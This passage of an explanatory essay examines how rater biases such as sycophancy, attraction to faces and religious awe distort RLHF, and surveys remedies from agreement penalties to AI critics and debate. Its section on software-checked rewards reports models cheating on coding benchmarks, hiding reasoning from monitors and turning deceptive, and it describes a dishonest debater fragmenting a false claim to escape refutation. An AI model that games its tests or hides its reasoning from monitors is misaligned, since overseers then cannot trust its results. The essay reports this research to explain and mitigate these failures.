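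One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists could describe the history of the universe as a blank beginning followed by a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that they cannot discover the real laws. The objection weakens Armstrong and Mindermann's further claim, offered only as a conjecture, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. It does less to rule out the reversed explanation. The difference between the sensible and reversed explanations doesn't matter for predicting behaviour, but a developer who trained a model on the reversed wants would give people the opposite of what they want.

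Another reply is that people judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that they cannot have derived from observation alone. One such assumption is that people rarely choose what they like least, which rules out the reversed explanation. But believers and sceptics may not share the assumptions needed to decide whether a vote for the saint expresses a value or an error.

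It might also help to look at how a person decides. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and calculate from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and guess from his confidence that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, we could see from the code which calculation it made, as long as the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean, but nobody can yet read a rater's brain that way.

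Experiments can help identify bias if the developer also assumes something about which judgments are better. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one, so passive observation cannot distinguish them. A developer could change the situation, for instance by giving raters three minutes instead of three seconds. If the raters then stop choosing the saint, the experiment shows only that their choices depend on time, but a developer who also assumes that slower judgments are better can call the quick choice an error.

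*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to learn people's biases from their behaviour. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximate planning method it required reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. The paper recommends combining data with what researchers already know about human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems allow for this because they concern a system that learns people's wants and errors together from a single stream of data, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

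A system that learns from people's behaviour can also change that behaviour. For example, a manipulative advertisement can lead people to buy a product, and the system then infers that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann, who give this example, say that an action overrides someone's preferences if it puts them in a situation where they choose badly by their own standards. An exploit does something close to this to a rater, but a developer can apply the definition only after deciding what the rater's standards are.

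### Penalising agreement

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose for sycophancy assumes that the developer already knows which feature is unwanted. When a user holds a false belief, it subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y)$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. Theorem 6 gives the size of the penalty:

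$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the base model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average among the rest. The model trained with this penalty is the closest to the model ordinary training would produce, among all models that agree with the user no more often than the base model does.

The same formula works for faces in clouds. If a face adds one point and the pictures are otherwise equal, the penalty is one point, and faces stay at 10% however hard the developer optimises. In the example where one plain cloud in a hundred is magnificent, the penalty is 0.83 points at β = 1. At β = 3 it is zero, because training makes faces rarer even without a penalty.

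The penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy but does not remove what the base model already has. It also requires software that can detect when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing. Their formula is untested, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score made best-of-N answers less sycophantic.

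Like the correction for attractive faces, this works only for a feature that somebody has thought of. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score outputs higher if they mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them more often, and their outputs then became training data for other models. A list of features to penalise, written in advance, would probably not have included mentions of goblins.

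### Giving doubtful choices less weight

The usual way of training a reward model treats every human choice as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let reliability vary from one choice to the next:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The number $b$ is the rationality that the formula assumes for that choice. (Horter and colleagues call it β, which here stands for optimisation pressure.) If $b$ is 0, the formula treats the choice as a coin toss, so the reward model learns nothing from it. They set $b$ using an AI judge's estimate, $D$, of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice:

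$$b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

The threshold $\theta$ sets the probability of bias at which the discount on a choice begins, and $k$ sets how abruptly it begins. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a $b$ of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02.

This can reverse the result of a vote. Suppose three raters pick a biased answer and one picks the correct answer. If $b$ is 1 for all of them, the biased answer scores 1.1 points higher. If $b$ is 0.1 for the three biased choices and still 1 for the correct one, the correct answer scores 1.6 points higher.

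Horter and colleagues tested the method on CogBias, a set of about 30,000 multiple-choice problems designed to trigger cognitive biases. They constructed the choices themselves rather than collecting them from human raters, favouring the biased answer in a fixed proportion of cases, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

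| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed rationality | Correct answers, varying rationality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the second row, training also amplified the bias. A quarter of the choices favoured the correct answer, but after ordinary training the model almost never gave it. Other fixed values of $b$, and random ones, did about as badly. The adjusted training did not significantly change the model's results on a separate test of truthfulness.

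The method depends on whether the judge can recognise a bias. For 21 types of bias, the judge was right more than 85% of the time, and accuracy on those types rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For four other types, the judge was close to guessing, and accuracy rose by at most one point. The team also used 20 labelled examples of each type to find cases where the judge was consistently wrong, so they could reverse its scores. Developers don't have to write a separate penalty for each bias with this method, but in this test they had to know the types in advance to calibrate the judge.

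Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, because an AI system decides that someone's stated preference is not their real one. They defend this by saying that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

### Raters' working conditions

A rater's judgments may also change with their state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that people who rate under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings. An auditor with a company's records could check whether raters' choices change during a session or after a series of distressing prompts.

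Without those records, an auditor could test finished models on 200 prompts divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. If strained raters shaped a model, it should be unusually quick to validate feelings on the distressing prompts but not on the neutral ones. One of the proposed measures compares the number of validating sentences, $V$, with the number that redirect the user to advice or help, $R$:

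$$\frac{V+1}{R+1}$$

A reply with five validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 3, and a reply with two of each scores 1.

The team plans to test its measures on three training stages of the open model Tulu 3, but had no results as of September 2026. Even a clear pattern in a model's answers would not prove that strain on raters caused it, because training data can produce the same pattern. The company's records would be more informative and could reveal drift in directions nobody had predicted, but they would not show a constant bias, such as a preference for attractive faces. If strain does distort ratings, the remedies are fair pay, psychological support and limits on distressing material, which would also benefit the raters.

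Raters may also need more time. Google DeepMind warns in its plan that people who are tired, or who struggle to evaluate an answer, may fall back on a rule such as "longer is better". More time could help even when no one has identified the bias, but it won't always be enough. The raters in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment used their full three minutes and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. They had no way to check the answers. Liang and colleagues' simulated customers had the same problem until they learned how their purchases had turned out.

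Developers who know about a particular bias can write instructions for raters that target it. Asking a precise question also helps somewhat, even without such instructions. In Mannering and colleagues' study, asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference reduced the influence of attractiveness but did not remove it. To reduce sycophancy, a developer could have answers rated by someone other than the person who wrote the prompt. This should help if Shapira and colleagues' untested prediction about people who rate answers to their own prompts is right.

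### Asking what is wrong

Developers could also ask raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that "better" combines accuracy, tone, detail and many other qualities whose importance depends on the situation. A model can easily learn to agree with raters instead of learning this combination. Errors such as a false claim or a contradiction can be checked separately and more easily, and each new prohibition narrows the range of acceptable answers.

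Cheng cites several methods that learn mainly from bad examples, but presents no new experiments. One of these methods penalised wrong reasoning without rewarding correct reasoning, and matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks. It worked because suppressing wrong answers made the model's existing plausible alternatives more likely. Mathematics has clear right answers, though, so this is weak evidence about feedback on conversation.

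People can also be biased about what they reject. Someone who dislikes a correction may mark it as rude, and a devout rater may mark a neutral description of their religion as disrespectful. Prohibitions can also conflict, contrary to Cheng's claim. If a user's faith teaches that the Earth is 6,000 years old, a model may be unable to state the facts without giving offence. Written rules can encourage sycophancy, as some of the AI-written criteria did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment.

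A written prohibition covers only what its author thought of, but asking raters an open question about what is wrong could reveal problems nobody expected. Cheng concedes that tone, creativity and helpfulness may be hard to handle this way, and would still use positive preferences for them.

### Rewards that software can check

When software can check an answer, developers can train the model on the result instead of on human ratings. This removes raters' biases from that part of training, even biases no one has identified, but it works only for tasks such as mathematics and code.

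Models can also exploit the checks. Rogero's report describes a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a coding benchmark. In June 2026, the software company Cursor used an AI auditor to review Claude Opus 4.8 Max's work on another benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the model's successful solutions came from finding a known answer. Asking a model not to cheat may do little. In tests METR published in 2025, the cheating rate was 80% with or without the words "Please do not cheat".

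Rogero concludes that no remedy yet keeps working as models become more capable. Tests that are harder to exploit reduce cheating, but stronger models find new ways around them. Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps to catch cheating, but if developers use the monitor's results in training, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat also became more deceptive, and that human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

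In inoculation prompting, a more successful method, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable. The model then learns to cheat as a way of following instructions, and is less likely to become deceptive in other situations. Nobody fully understands why this works, and the method has gaps. In principle, developers could also tell the model during training to write whatever the rater will like, then leave out that instruction afterwards. They would not need a list of biases to do this, but Rogero describes the method only as a remedy for cheating.

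### AI help for raters

A reviewer who points out flaws could help a person judge work that is too long or difficult to check alone. Google DeepMind's plan gives the example of a lawyer with a contract thousands of pages long. An AI critic could point to a few suspicious lines, which the lawyer could then check quickly.

In experiments, raters caught more bugs in AI-written code when they had help from OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT. But according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. Google DeepMind also warns in its plan that raters may come to rely too much on the assistant, especially if it gives them an answer with a persuasive explanation.

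In debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, and a person judges who is right. This works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. A dishonest debater might avoid refutation by splitting a false claim into so many parts that neither side can find the faulty one.

The debate results reviewed in Google DeepMind's plan are mixed. Two early studies with human debaters did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A later one did, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In another experiment, where an AI judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly. Training models to debate improved a judge's accuracy by about 4% in one study. The experiments with AI debaters used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they may be a poor guide to how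 well AI debate would work now.

Unlike a penalty, a critic can point out flaws that nobody listed in advance. But developers also train some critics on human ratings. If people find a certain kind of criticism convincing for the wrong reasons, those critics can learn to produce it.

### Awe and piety

Several of these methods work poorly for awe and piety because there is no correct amount of either. An AI judge that gives less weight to biased choices would have to determine whether a devout rater's vote for a saint was a mistake. The experiments on awe and religion provide no evidence comparable to what Horter and colleagues rely on for cognitive biases. An audit might show that religious pictures win more votes at Easter or during Ramadan, but not whether the votes in those weeks are more or less sincere.

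A critic model could help raters judge profound-sounding text by flagging when a grand paragraph answers none of the user's questions, or when software could have assembled its sentences at random. The same criticism would be misplaced for a prayer the user had asked for, because a prayer does not have to contain useful information.

It might also help to ask raters separately how accurate a text is and how moving it is. Developers could then ignore the second score for a medical question but use it for a poem. This would need testing, because raters who find a text moving may still judge it more accurate, just as attractive faces affected judgments of image fidelity.

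For religious imagery, the most practical target is probably symbols that nobody asked for. Software could check whether a picture contains a cross or a halo and whether the prompt called for one, so nobody would have to decide whether reverence is a bias. Shapira and colleagues' penalty could then keep training from making unrequested symbols more common, and people could still ask for them. But the penalty would hold the symbols at the base model's rate, which is not neutral. If the training data contained far more Christian art than Hindu art, for example, the penalty would leave that imbalance in place.
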